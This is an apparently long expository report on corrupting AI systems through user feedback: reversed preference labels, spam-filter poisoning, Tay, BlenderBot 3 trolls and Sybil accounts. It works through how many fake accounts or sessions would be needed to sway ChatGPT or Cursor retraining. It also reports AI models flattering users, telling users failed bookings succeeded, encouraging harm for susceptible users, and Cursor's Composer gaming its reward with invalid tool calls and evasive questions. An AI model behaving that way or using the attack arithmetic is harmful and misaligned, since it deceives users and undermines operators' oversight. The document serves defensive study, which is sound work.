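Filters can mistake reversed preferences for honest minority opinions, so Wu and colleagues recommend using many raters, giving each a small part of the work, and deciding every comparison by majority vote. They note that 70 people labeled one public dataset of about 330,000 items, so four dishonest raters could have poisoned nearly 6% of it.

If three raters chosen at random from the 70 judge each comparison and the majority decides, the four dishonest raters would hold a majority in only about 0.7% of cases, by a rough calculation. A single dishonest rater can still decide the vote when the two honest raters disagree, so majority voting protects least on contested questions. It also requires the developer to pay for three times as many ratings.

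Another approach is to limit the damage without identifying which comparisons were reversed. In a second paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai use the fixed shift β · v to calculate how much harm each comparison could do if someone had reversed it. The developer then removes those that could do the most harm, even if their labels are honest. In tests, attackers reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons, and the researchers measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data.

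The defence reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018 against an attacker who reversed the comparisons with the largest shifts. This is close to the defence's best case, because it removes essentially the same comparisons that the attacker reversed. Against a targeted attack, a version that also penalises large changes to the model reached 0.118, which is 9.3% lower than the 0.130 reached with the penalty alone. The developer must guess the maximum number of reversals, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low. If the guess is too high, the defence discards honest data. The defence can also do more harm than the attack when the attack is small.

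The main tested remedy for judges that accept empty answers is to build judges that resist them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that its own hardened models resisted its ten test inputs better than the other models did. This helps against known tricks, but it does not show that the hardened judges would withstand a search for new ones, like the search that found high-scoring gibberish.

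Developers could also combine several judges, but few studies have measured how well this holds up against deliberate attacks. Reward models trained on the same poisoned comparisons will tend to share the same bias, so each would need its own raters. Language models from different companies can share weaknesses too, as shown by the short answers that deceived several of them.

New human ratings are the most direct check on a judge, but there is little evidence on how well they work against such attacks. In Entezami and Naseh's mildest attack, DistilBERT's accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points. A developer who knew the normal accuracy would need about 2,100 new ratings on random subjects for a drop of this size to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Far fewer ratings could reveal the same tampering if the developer concentrated them on sensitive subjects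 and guessed which ones an attacker would choose.

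## Spam filters and chatbots that learned from the public

The attacks on reward models and AI judges described so far were experiments, but attackers have also targeted live systems that learn from their users, including spam filters. A spam filter sorts email into the inbox or the spam folder, users correct its mistakes, and the provider trains the next version partly on those corrections. Anyone with an account can supply corrections, which gives this process the same weak point as a full retraining loop. It isn't a full loop itself because the filter doesn't write the emails.

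### False reports to Gmail

*In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* (Elie Bursztein, 2016) explains that users' reports of what is and isn't spam help Google build better filters. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups abuse this by regularly reporting massive amounts of spam as legitimate, hoping that the next filter will let their emails through. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them shifted the filter.

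Attackers also use reports and ratings against other people. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. Some attackers buy fake likes for innocent people's content, either to cover their own tracks or to get those people punished. An operator who penalises whoever benefits from fake votes would therefore give attackers another way to harm innocent people.

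Honest users are better at correcting attacks that let spam through than attacks that block legitimate email. They see spam in their inbox and can report it with a swipe. Bursztein points out that users rarely look in their spam folders, so few notice when the filter blocks a legitimate sender. Few users will therefore correct an attack that gets a competitor's emails blocked, much as honest selectors cannot choose a good answer that is no longer among the candidates.

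### A dictionary sent as spam

An attacker can corrupt a spam filter even if every user reports honestly. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends spam emails full of ordinary words. When the victim correctly labels them as spam, the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate emails that contain them.

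SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 and 1:

score(w) = s / (s + l)

where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and l is the share of legitimate emails that do. (A further correction matters mainly for very rare words.) Suppose an organisation trains the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a word appears in 5 of the former and 20 of the latter. Its score is 0.20, which points to legitimate mail. If the attacker adds 101 spam emails containing the word, the score rises to 0.84. A word that appears in 250 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails also starts at 0.20, but the same attack raises it only to 0.26. As with votes on obscure questions, a small attack has most effect where there is little honest data to oppose it.

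In the experiment, each attack email contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate emails, which would have made it useless to most users. Because each attack email was so long, the attacker's share of the words was much larger than 1%. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together, so at 1% they would have supplied about three-quarters of all the words.

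A narrower attack is meant to block one particular email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The researchers added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 and tried to block 20 different target emails. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification of the target changed in 60% of cases.

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences:

- Reject On Negative Impact measures the harm each email does. It trains small filters with and without the email, compares their mistakes on 50 other messages, and discards the email if it makes the results much worse. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary email and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam emails. It could not recognise the narrower attack, because the harm appears only when the target email arrives.
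- The dynamic threshold defence adjusts the scores at which the filter calls an email spam or legitimate. No legitimate emails then ended up as spam, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the messages.

The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, describes a similar later attack on antivirus companies. An unknown person uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to a popular site for sharing viruses. Several companies began to classify the copies as ransomware, although most of the copies would not run. The person had chosen what the companies would learn from, without casting any votes.

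### What is known about Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It soon began posting racist, antisemitic and homophobic messages, and the company took it offline within a day. There is little evidence that the public corrupted Tay by teaching it bad things, though people often cite it as proof that this can happen.

Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. According to PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed*, Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted that Microsoft had overlooked this kind of attack. He did not explain how the attack worked, but he wrote that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people.

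Users could make Tay repeat a sentence by telling it to "repeat after me". PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay also learned these sentences and used them again later. If so, a few users changed what everyone else saw. Otherwise, they had found an embarrassing feature but had not changed the model. Some offensive replies were not simple repetitions, but they could have come from the material Microsoft used to build Tay, so they don't show whether Tay learned from its users.

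Outside experts disagreed with the popular account. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that the feature was a hand-written rule left over from older chatbot software, and that poor testing was to blame. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist, wrote in *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) that Tay did incorporate text from its conversations into its replies and tweets, but he doubted that "learning" was the right word for recording and reassembling other people's sentences.

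The *Case Studies Page* is much more definite. It lists Tay as a case of poisoning, in which users coordinated to exploit the feedback loop and corrupted the training data. The entry's only listed sources are Lee's apology and a magazine article, so it does not appear to be a late admission by Microsoft, even though the company helped to create the catalogue, as it announced in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Tay shows that a hostile crowd can make a chatbot misbehave in public within hours, but it is weak evidence that such a crowd can change a model through retraining.

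### BlenderBot 3 and its users

Meta's BlenderBot 3 is much better documented. Meta opened this chatbot to adults in the United States in August 2022 to study how a model can learn from the public. Users could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and could give a reason for a thumbs down. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta would retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it during conversations. This gave the researchers time to examine the votes before retraining.

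In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this rough measure, about 30% of participants were abusive or tried to provoke the bot.

These users' votes were less dangerous than their language might suggest. They voted less often, so going by the reported rates, their conversations contained about 29% of the bot's messages but only about a fifth of the votes. Many of their votes also seemed sincere. Three paid raters judged samples of the bot's messages, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the users' votes.

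| User's vote on the bot's message | Raters called it good, standard conversations | Raters called it good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No vote | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Even in adversarial conversations, the raters liked messages with a thumbs up more than messages without a vote, and much more than those with a thumbs down. An operator who discarded the votes of everyone who was rude to the bot would lose useful information.

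Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 of these votes, and it predicted the paid raters' verdicts with 80.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 82.0% after they removed users whose votes too often contradicted the predictions of a model trained on the rest of the data. Training instead on about a quarter as many ratings (22,928) from paid raters, who had been recruited and tested, improved accuracy far more than the filter did, to 88.8%. Adding the filtered public votes to these ratings raised it only to 89.2%.

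The researchers then used a reward model to retrain the chatbot. Paid raters judged 94.4% of the new version's responses to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original. In a test with a smaller version, the researchers also had the retrained model generate new responses, scored them and trained it on them again. The share of responses that the reward model rated as good rose from 83.3% to 90.4% after one round and 94.5% after two. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the chatbot had been trained to score well on the same reward model. Still, BlenderBot 3 is a documented case of a model improving with help from a public that included many hostile users. Those users had no common goal, however, and an organised group might have done more harm.

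### Single votes or whole users

The filter came from a companion study by Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They wanted to separate helpful users from trolls, who deliberately give bad feedback. Their main test, SafetyMix, used real sentences but simulated users, who each labelled about ten sentences as safe or unsafe. Half the users were honest, and in most tests the trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 of these labels and tested it on clean data.

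For every filter, the developer first divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part and compares its predictions with the labels in the remaining part. One filter then removes every label that contradicts the prediction. Another removes everything from users with too many contradictions. The researchers also tried combining the two, and a softer method that scores each label based partly on the same user's other labels.

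Trolls are easier to detect from several of a user's labels than from one. As a rough calculation, suppose the model's predictions are right 80% of the time. An honest user then contradicts the model on 20% of sentences, and a troll who gives the wrong label 80% of the time contradicts it on 68%. A single contradiction is weak evidence of trolling, since honest users also contradict the model. But if the developer removes everyone who contradicts the model on at least five out of ten sentences, this removes about 94% of trolls and only 3% of honest users.

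The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong, on average over safe and unsafe sentences.

| Filter | All users honest | Half trolls, 80% wrong labels | Half "gaslight trolls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Softer score per label and user | 4% | 15% | 30% |
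| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined method removed most of the damage done by ordinary trolls. Only removing users worked less well, because it also threw away the correct labels that trolls sometimes give.

None of the methods worked against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe sentences that are hard to recognise and label them all as safe. Blending each label with the model's own prediction left the error at 21%, the same as with no filter, and every other method raised it. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data lacks correctly labelled sentences of this kind. A model that learns from such data may agree with the trolls and treat honest labels as suspicious. The filter for single labels caught only 12% of the troll examples, and 71% of the examples it removed were not from trolls. A filter that learns what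 is normal from the votes themselves needs an honest majority on each kind of question, not just overall.

The researchers also tried two of the methods on 527 messages from real users to BlenderBot 3. As before, considering a user's other messages made it easier to find the bad ones. This test covered what people wrote, not how they voted. Neither test covered repeated retraining, and the researchers say they don't know whether errors would build up or correct themselves over several rounds.

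### Honest people with unusual opinions

Filters like these can mistake unusual honest users for attackers. Someone from a small religious community, for example, may consistently dislike answers that most people find harmless. If such a user contradicts the model half the time, the rule that removed only 3% of typical honest users would have a 62% chance of removing this one. Collecting more votes doesn't help if the person really disagrees with the majority. With the same cutoff of one half, a user who contradicts the model 60% of the time has an 83% chance of being removed after ten votes and a 98% chance after a hundred.

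The experiments with BlenderBot 3 provide little evidence of how serious this problem is. In SafetyMix, every sentence has a correct label and honest users always give it, so there are no legitimate minorities. Xu and colleagues tested their reward models only on messages on which all three raters agreed, which excluded the contested cases. Yet disagreement was common. In standard conversations, the raters approved of more than half the messages that users had called nonsensical.

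One alternative to excluding people is to give suspicious votes less weight. In SafetyMix, the softer scoring method did no measurable harm when all users were honest. But it still removed labels that scored below a cutoff, and giving every dissenter half a vote would still partly silence minorities.

A better approach may be to test users on questions with clear answers. Ju and colleagues did this with their paid raters, mixing in a conversation with a known answer and discarding the work of anyone who got it wrong. A person with unusual taste can pass such a test, while someone who clicks at random will often fail. A patient attacker can also pass, so the test mainly removes careless voters. Removing them still helps because they lower the share of votes an attacker needs.

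An operator can also look at how people vote instead of what they vote for. Hundreds of new accounts that vote on the same few answers within an hour are suspicious whichever way they vote. Bursztein reports that attacks on Gmail come in bursts, and that a 40-fold increase from one day to the next is not unusual. But honest users also react together, such as when a chatbot's mistake makes the news, so an operator should probably hold such votes for review before rejecting them.

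### Voting rules that limit exaggeration

Some ways of combining votes limit attackers' influence even when nobody knows who the attackers are. Suppose users vote on how long a chatbot's answers should be. Honest users' requests are spread evenly between 100 and 300 words, and attackers, who make up 10% of the voters, ask for 10,000. The average request is 1,180 words, but the median, the value with half the requests below it and half above, is 211. If a third of the voters are attackers, the median is 250, which is still within the range honest users want. The protection disappears once attackers make up half the voters.

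The median is also strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can get a better result by lying, as long as everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal. Someone who wants 280 words when the median is 211 gains nothing by asking for 10,000, because 280 is already above the median and a higher request wouldn't change it. Asking for less than 211 could only move the result further from 280.

This property does not stop sabotage, because a saboteur who wants a bad result can honestly vote for it. When users choose between two answers, the corresponding rule is majority voting, and an attacker with a minority of the votes can still win if honest users are divided. When at least three options can win, a voting rule without an element of chance can be strategy-proof for all possible preferences only if one voter decides everything, according to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s.

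A developer could apply the median to reward models by dividing the voters into groups, training one reward model per group and using the median score for each output. If most groups contain no attackers, the median stays within the range of the honest groups' scores. Twenty hostile accounts can corrupt at most 20 groups, so 41 groups would always be enough. However, each reward model would learn from only about one forty-first of the data and would therefore be less accurate.

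### One person with many accounts

The guarantee for 41 groups and most limits on individual voters depend on the number of hostile accounts. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving a user's reports less weight as that user submits more, to prevent a small group from dominating the training data. He also advises comparing each new filter with the previous one and checking it against a fixed set of examples before release.

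Limits per account can make an attack much more expensive. Let V be the number of honest votes on a subject and c the highest number of votes that count from one account. To reach a hostile share of φ, the attacker needs

φ · V / ((1 − φ) · c)

accounts. With pools of two and honest users who favour the good answer 60 to 40, the takeover threshold is one sixth. If there are 20,000 honest votes, an attacker needs 4,000 to reach it. Eight accounts with 500 votes each would be enough without a limit. If only five votes per account count, the attacker needs 800 accounts. Honest users who rarely vote would lose nothing.

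On obscure subjects, V is small, so an attacker needs few accounts. In the earlier example with 500 honest votes, 20 accounts casting five votes each would reach the threshold. Limiting each account to one vote per question would raise the number needed to 100.

Giving less weight to frequent voters has a similar effect. If a user's second vote counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much and so on, 500 votes from one account count as about 6.8, while single votes from 500 accounts still count as 500. Any rule that gives later votes less weight than the first rewards people who spread their votes over many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A rule that gives every vote the same weight removes this incentive but places no limit on a single busy account.

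The defence therefore depends on how much an additional account costs. Bursztein notes that widespread limits on accounts and internet addresses have helped create busy black markets for both. Operators can require a phone number or a payment, but this also keeps out some honest users, especially those who are poor or need anonymity.

Reputation systems also make attacks harder, by giving an account influence only after it has a record of good votes. An attacker can build this record by voting honestly most of the time. In the earlier example, where a user is removed after at least five contradictions in ten votes, someone who casts nine honest votes and one hostile vote faces only a 7% risk of removal, if the model is right about the targeted question as often as about others. The penalty for conspicuous changes in Wei and Zhang's attack is similarly meant to avoid detection.

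To keep up this disguise, an attacker who wants to cast 200 hostile votes, as in the experiment with false facts, would also have to cast 1,800 honest ones. At one vote per minute, this would take more than 33 hours, most of it spent giving the operator useful feedback. Software could vote much faster, so the operator would also have to make sure that each vote takes human effort.

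## ChatGPT and Cursor: commercial models retrained on user reactions

Limits on accounts matter most where user reactions can noticeably change a commercial model. Two companies have described such changes, both unwanted. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and it later said their votes were probably part of the cause. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described how its coding model had learned to exploit the way the company turned user reactions into rewards. Neither company mentions an attacker, so we can only infer how an attack on either service would work.

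### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a provider puts before every conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

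To train such an update, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals and makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

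Changes that each pass testing alone can fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer leads a flattering one by 0.20 points of total reward, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.12. A developer who tests either change alone still finds the frank answer ahead by 0.08. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training makes it more common. After just one of the changes, hostile voters could put the flattering answer ahead with votes worth slightly more than 0.08 points, instead of slightly more than 0.20.

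If honest users prefer flattery more than half the time, the takeover threshold is zero, and the model drifts towards flattery without an attacker. OpenAI did not disclose the weight of the new signal or the share of users who preferred the flattering answers in its two statements, so it is unclear how much of the change came from votes.

### What the tests before release showed

OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which used fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their votes, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test specifically for sycophancy.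 The company released the update based on the A/B results and later called this the wrong decision.

People who talked to the model noticed a problem that the measurements did not show, but accounts differ on how clearly they warned about it. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said that users preferred this version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

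The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up votes, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. An attacker could probably benefit too, because some hostile accounts that voted during training would later be assigned to the test group and vote for the version they had helped to make. Random assignment would keep their share of the test group about the same as their share of all users, so they could sway a close result but not dominate it.

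Changes in a model's behavior on one narrow subject are harder to detect. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns the subject an attacker has chosen, an A/B test with a million conversations contains about ten of them, too few to noticeably move the average. Offline tests would also miss the change unless they included a question on that subject.

### New release rules and the limits of rollback

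After the incident, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Some of these measures should make an attack harder, though OpenAI did not present them as defences. An attacker can't override an expert tester's objection with votes. But a few testers can try only a few subjects, so their veto protects the model's general manner better than its accuracy on any particular fact. Long-term satisfaction is harder to fake than a vote because the accounts have to stay active and plausible for a long time. Early testing by volunteers might instead help an attacker, because anyone who wants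 to influence the model has a reason to sign up, and hostile accounts could make up a larger share of the volunteers than of ordinary users.

A company can roll back a model before it knows what went wrong. OpenAI restored the old version on Monday and was still working out the causes when it published its longer statement on Friday. But the restored version can have flaws too. According to The Decoder, OpenAI went back to the March version, which had its own problems with sycophancy. A rollback also does not change what users want. The Decoder reports that by October the company had brought back a warmer tone and customizable personalities because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. Attackers who kept their accounts through a rollback could also start again with the next update.

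The fault was also easy to see. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and a change in its general tone caused a backlash within days. A false statement about one obscure product would reach far fewer people, and most of them would have no reason to doubt it.

### A model that behaves well with 98% of users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, described a less visible way for training on approval to go wrong. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users simulated by other language models. They trained it with KTO, the method Hillel and colleagues used in their experiment with false facts.

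When every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about being tempted to do things such as take drugs or steal, and the model learned to encourage them.

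The researchers then made only 2% of the users in these therapy-like conversations susceptible, meaning that they approved of harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with some information about the user's character. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and proper advice to the other 98%, even when the information did not describe anyone as gullible.

A model can adapt its answers to the user, so retraining can favour a different answer for each recognisable kind of user, just as it can for each question. A group of 2% can therefore determine the answers it receives, even though it would normally be far too small to determine an answer given to everyone. Suppose ordinary users approve of a responsible answer 80% of the time and a harmful one 20% of the time, and these rates are reversed for the susceptible 2%. If everyone gets responsible answers,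 the average approval is 78.8%. If only the susceptible users get harmful answers, approval rises to 80%, so the harmful change would appear as an improvement in an A/B test.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that develops without an attacker, with the user's character as the trigger. They think users could probably create such behaviour on purpose through their feedback, but did not test this. To harm a particular group, an attacker might then need only enough accounts resembling its members to outvote the real ones.

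Adding general safety data as a defence did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Much less reference data stopped the attack in the two-answer example. The safety data mostly concerned other conversations, which may be why it did not compete with the harmful answers.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the problem. But in the booking test, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

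All the users in these experiments were artificial, including in the tests that found similar behaviour in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. The ChatGPT update is real-world evidence that votes can reward the wrong thing, though OpenAI described flattery of users in general, not the targeting of a few.

### Cursor's loop for autocomplete

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas Cursor has retrained models on user reactions several times a day. Cursor started with Tab, a model that suggests the next change while a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company uses programmers' decisions on whether to accept suggestions. The service receives more than 400 million requests a day.

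In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing if it stays silent. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible jumps to other places in the code.

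After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher proportion of them. Given the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 · 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

The cutoff also suggests what an attacker would need, at least under the simplified reward. Suppose attackers reject a useful suggestion every time they see it. The overall acceptance rate is then (1 − φ) · p, which drops below 25% when

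φ > 1 − 0.25/p

To suppress a suggestion that honest users accept 40% of the time, attackers need to supply 37.5% of the reactions to it, or 16.7% if honest users accept it 30% of the time. Once the model stops showing the suggestion, honest users have nothing to accept, so the suppression could outlast the attack. Promoting a bad suggestion that honest users accept 5% of the time would take about 21% of the reactions. These are shares of the reactions to one kind of suggestion, not of all Cursor's traffic.

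### A new coding model every five hours

Composer is Cursor's larger model. It can work through a whole task, reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor gives users the current version and records how they respond to its work.
2. It turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards.
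3. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's parameters.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Both loops are fast because the training method works best on reactions to the current model. Training on reactions to an older version increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in a small prototype that learned during use. With one training method, reusing interactions for up to 25 updates helped, but keeping them longer made the training unstable.

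Cursor measured the benefit in A/B tests of Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles they took. None of these measures needs a vote button, and Cursor can learn from what people do with the code, so even users who never rate anything affect the model.

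### Rewards that Composer learned to exploit

Composer also learned to score well without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a bad score for a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

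In a subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until staff noticed the trend and changed the reward.

The broken tool calls suggest a risk in filtering feedback, although Cursor does not connect it to sabotage. If a provider discards certain kinds of examples, the model gets no penalty for what it does in them and may learn to produce more of them.

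Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are more common in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want working software and react badly. This is a fair point about faults that users can see, but user reactions offer less protection against insecure code of the kind Hillel and colleagues promoted with votes, since that code works and users may well keep it. A reward for edits that stay in place would then favour insecure edits along with good ones.

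### What an attacker would have to control

An attacker needs votes to influence ChatGPT's retraining. If 1% of 500 million weekly users each voted once a week, there would be five million votes, and an attacker who wanted 5% of the total would need about 263,000 accounts with one vote each. The 1% figure is a guess, but changing the model's general manner would clearly take a very large operation. For an attack on a single obscure claim, the main obstacle might be the other reward signals, which could still favour the true answer.

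An attacker on Cursor needs realistic work sessions. The attacker would control the prompt by choosing the task and the code, and control the reaction by responding to the model's edits as though they were good or bad. Each session takes more effort than a click. If a batch held two billion tokens and a typical session 20,000, the batch would contain 100,000 sessions, and a 1% share would mean 1,000 hostile sessions every five hours. Software could run them, but their regularity might make them detectable.

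According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode. An attacker's share of the training data therefore depends only on the users who leave it off. If half the honest users turned it on, an attacker would need half as many accounts to reach the same share.

Cursor's plans could also change the number of reactions an attacker needs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give Composer longer tasks and to check on it less often, so reactions would be rarer but more informative. A hostile reaction would then count for more but take longer to produce. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A few dishonest employees could make up a large share of such a version's users, although the damage would mostly stay inside their own organisation.

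Large batches are only a partial defence. They dilute an attacker who can produce only a fixed number of reactions, but they can help one who maintains a fixed share. Cursor uses large batches because individual reactions are noisy, and averaging out the noise also makes a small, consistent bias easier for the training to pick up. Suppose honest users keep half of all edits of a certain kind, and attackers, who produce 1% of the reactions, reject every one. This lowers the average keep rate by half a percentage point. With 10,000 reactions, random variation is about as large (one standard error is 0.5 points). With a million, the standard error is only 0.05 points, so the bias stands out clearly if attackers still produce 1% of the reactions.

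### Fast cycles and repair

Fast retraining leaves a developer less time to notice an attack. The table converts rounds into time for the earlier example, with pools of two and a 60-to-40 honest preference, to show how long a bad answer takes to rise from 1% to 50% of the output.

| Hostile share (φ) | Rounds needed | One round a month | One every five hours | One every two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
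| 20% | 117 | Almost 10 years | 24 days | 10 days |
| 33% | 25 | 2 years | 5 days | 2 days |

These times are probably too short for Cursor, because each update adjusts the existing model and may change it much less than a full round of retraining on selected outputs. Smaller, more frequent updates may change the model no faster overall. The table shows only that the number of rounds by itself offers little protection when rounds are short.

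Honest reactions also take effect faster, so retraining could undo the damage within days or weeks after an attack ends if the model still gives the good answer regularly. Cursor trains mainly on fresh reactions, so old hostile ones soon leave the training data.

Rollback is more complicated when a model is retrained every five hours, because after three weeks there are about 100 versions to choose from. If a test can detect the fault, and the fault persists once it appears, staff can find the first bad version in about seven tests by repeatedly halving the range. But a gradual attack may have no clear starting point, and going back three weeks would also discard three weeks of legitimate improvement. To keep that improvement, the operator could correct the fault in the current version, but would then have to know exactly what the attacker had changed.

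Staged release has a similar difficulty. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to conclude that its update was a mistake. At its fastest pace, Cursor would have released about ten new versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. Holding every version back for two days would largely defeat the purpose of a fast loop. A compromise would be to leave a small group of users on an older version for several weeks and compare their experience with everyone else's.

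### Gradual changes that a test can miss

Cursor checks each version for significant regressions. If it compares a new version only with the previous one, a slow decline could pass every check. Suppose the company tolerates a drop of up to one percentage point in some measure of code security, and an attack causes a drop of 0.1 points per version. Every release would pass, but after 100 releases the score would be 10 points lower. If Cursor also compared each version with a fixed older one, it would catch the decline after about ten releases, assuming exact scores. Bursztein gives similar advice for spam filters.

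Test scores are not exact. On a test with 500 tasks and a success rate of 60%, the scores of two versions would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for the difference to exceed two standard errors, assuming independent results. Running both versions on the same tasks several times reduces this margin, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time for that.

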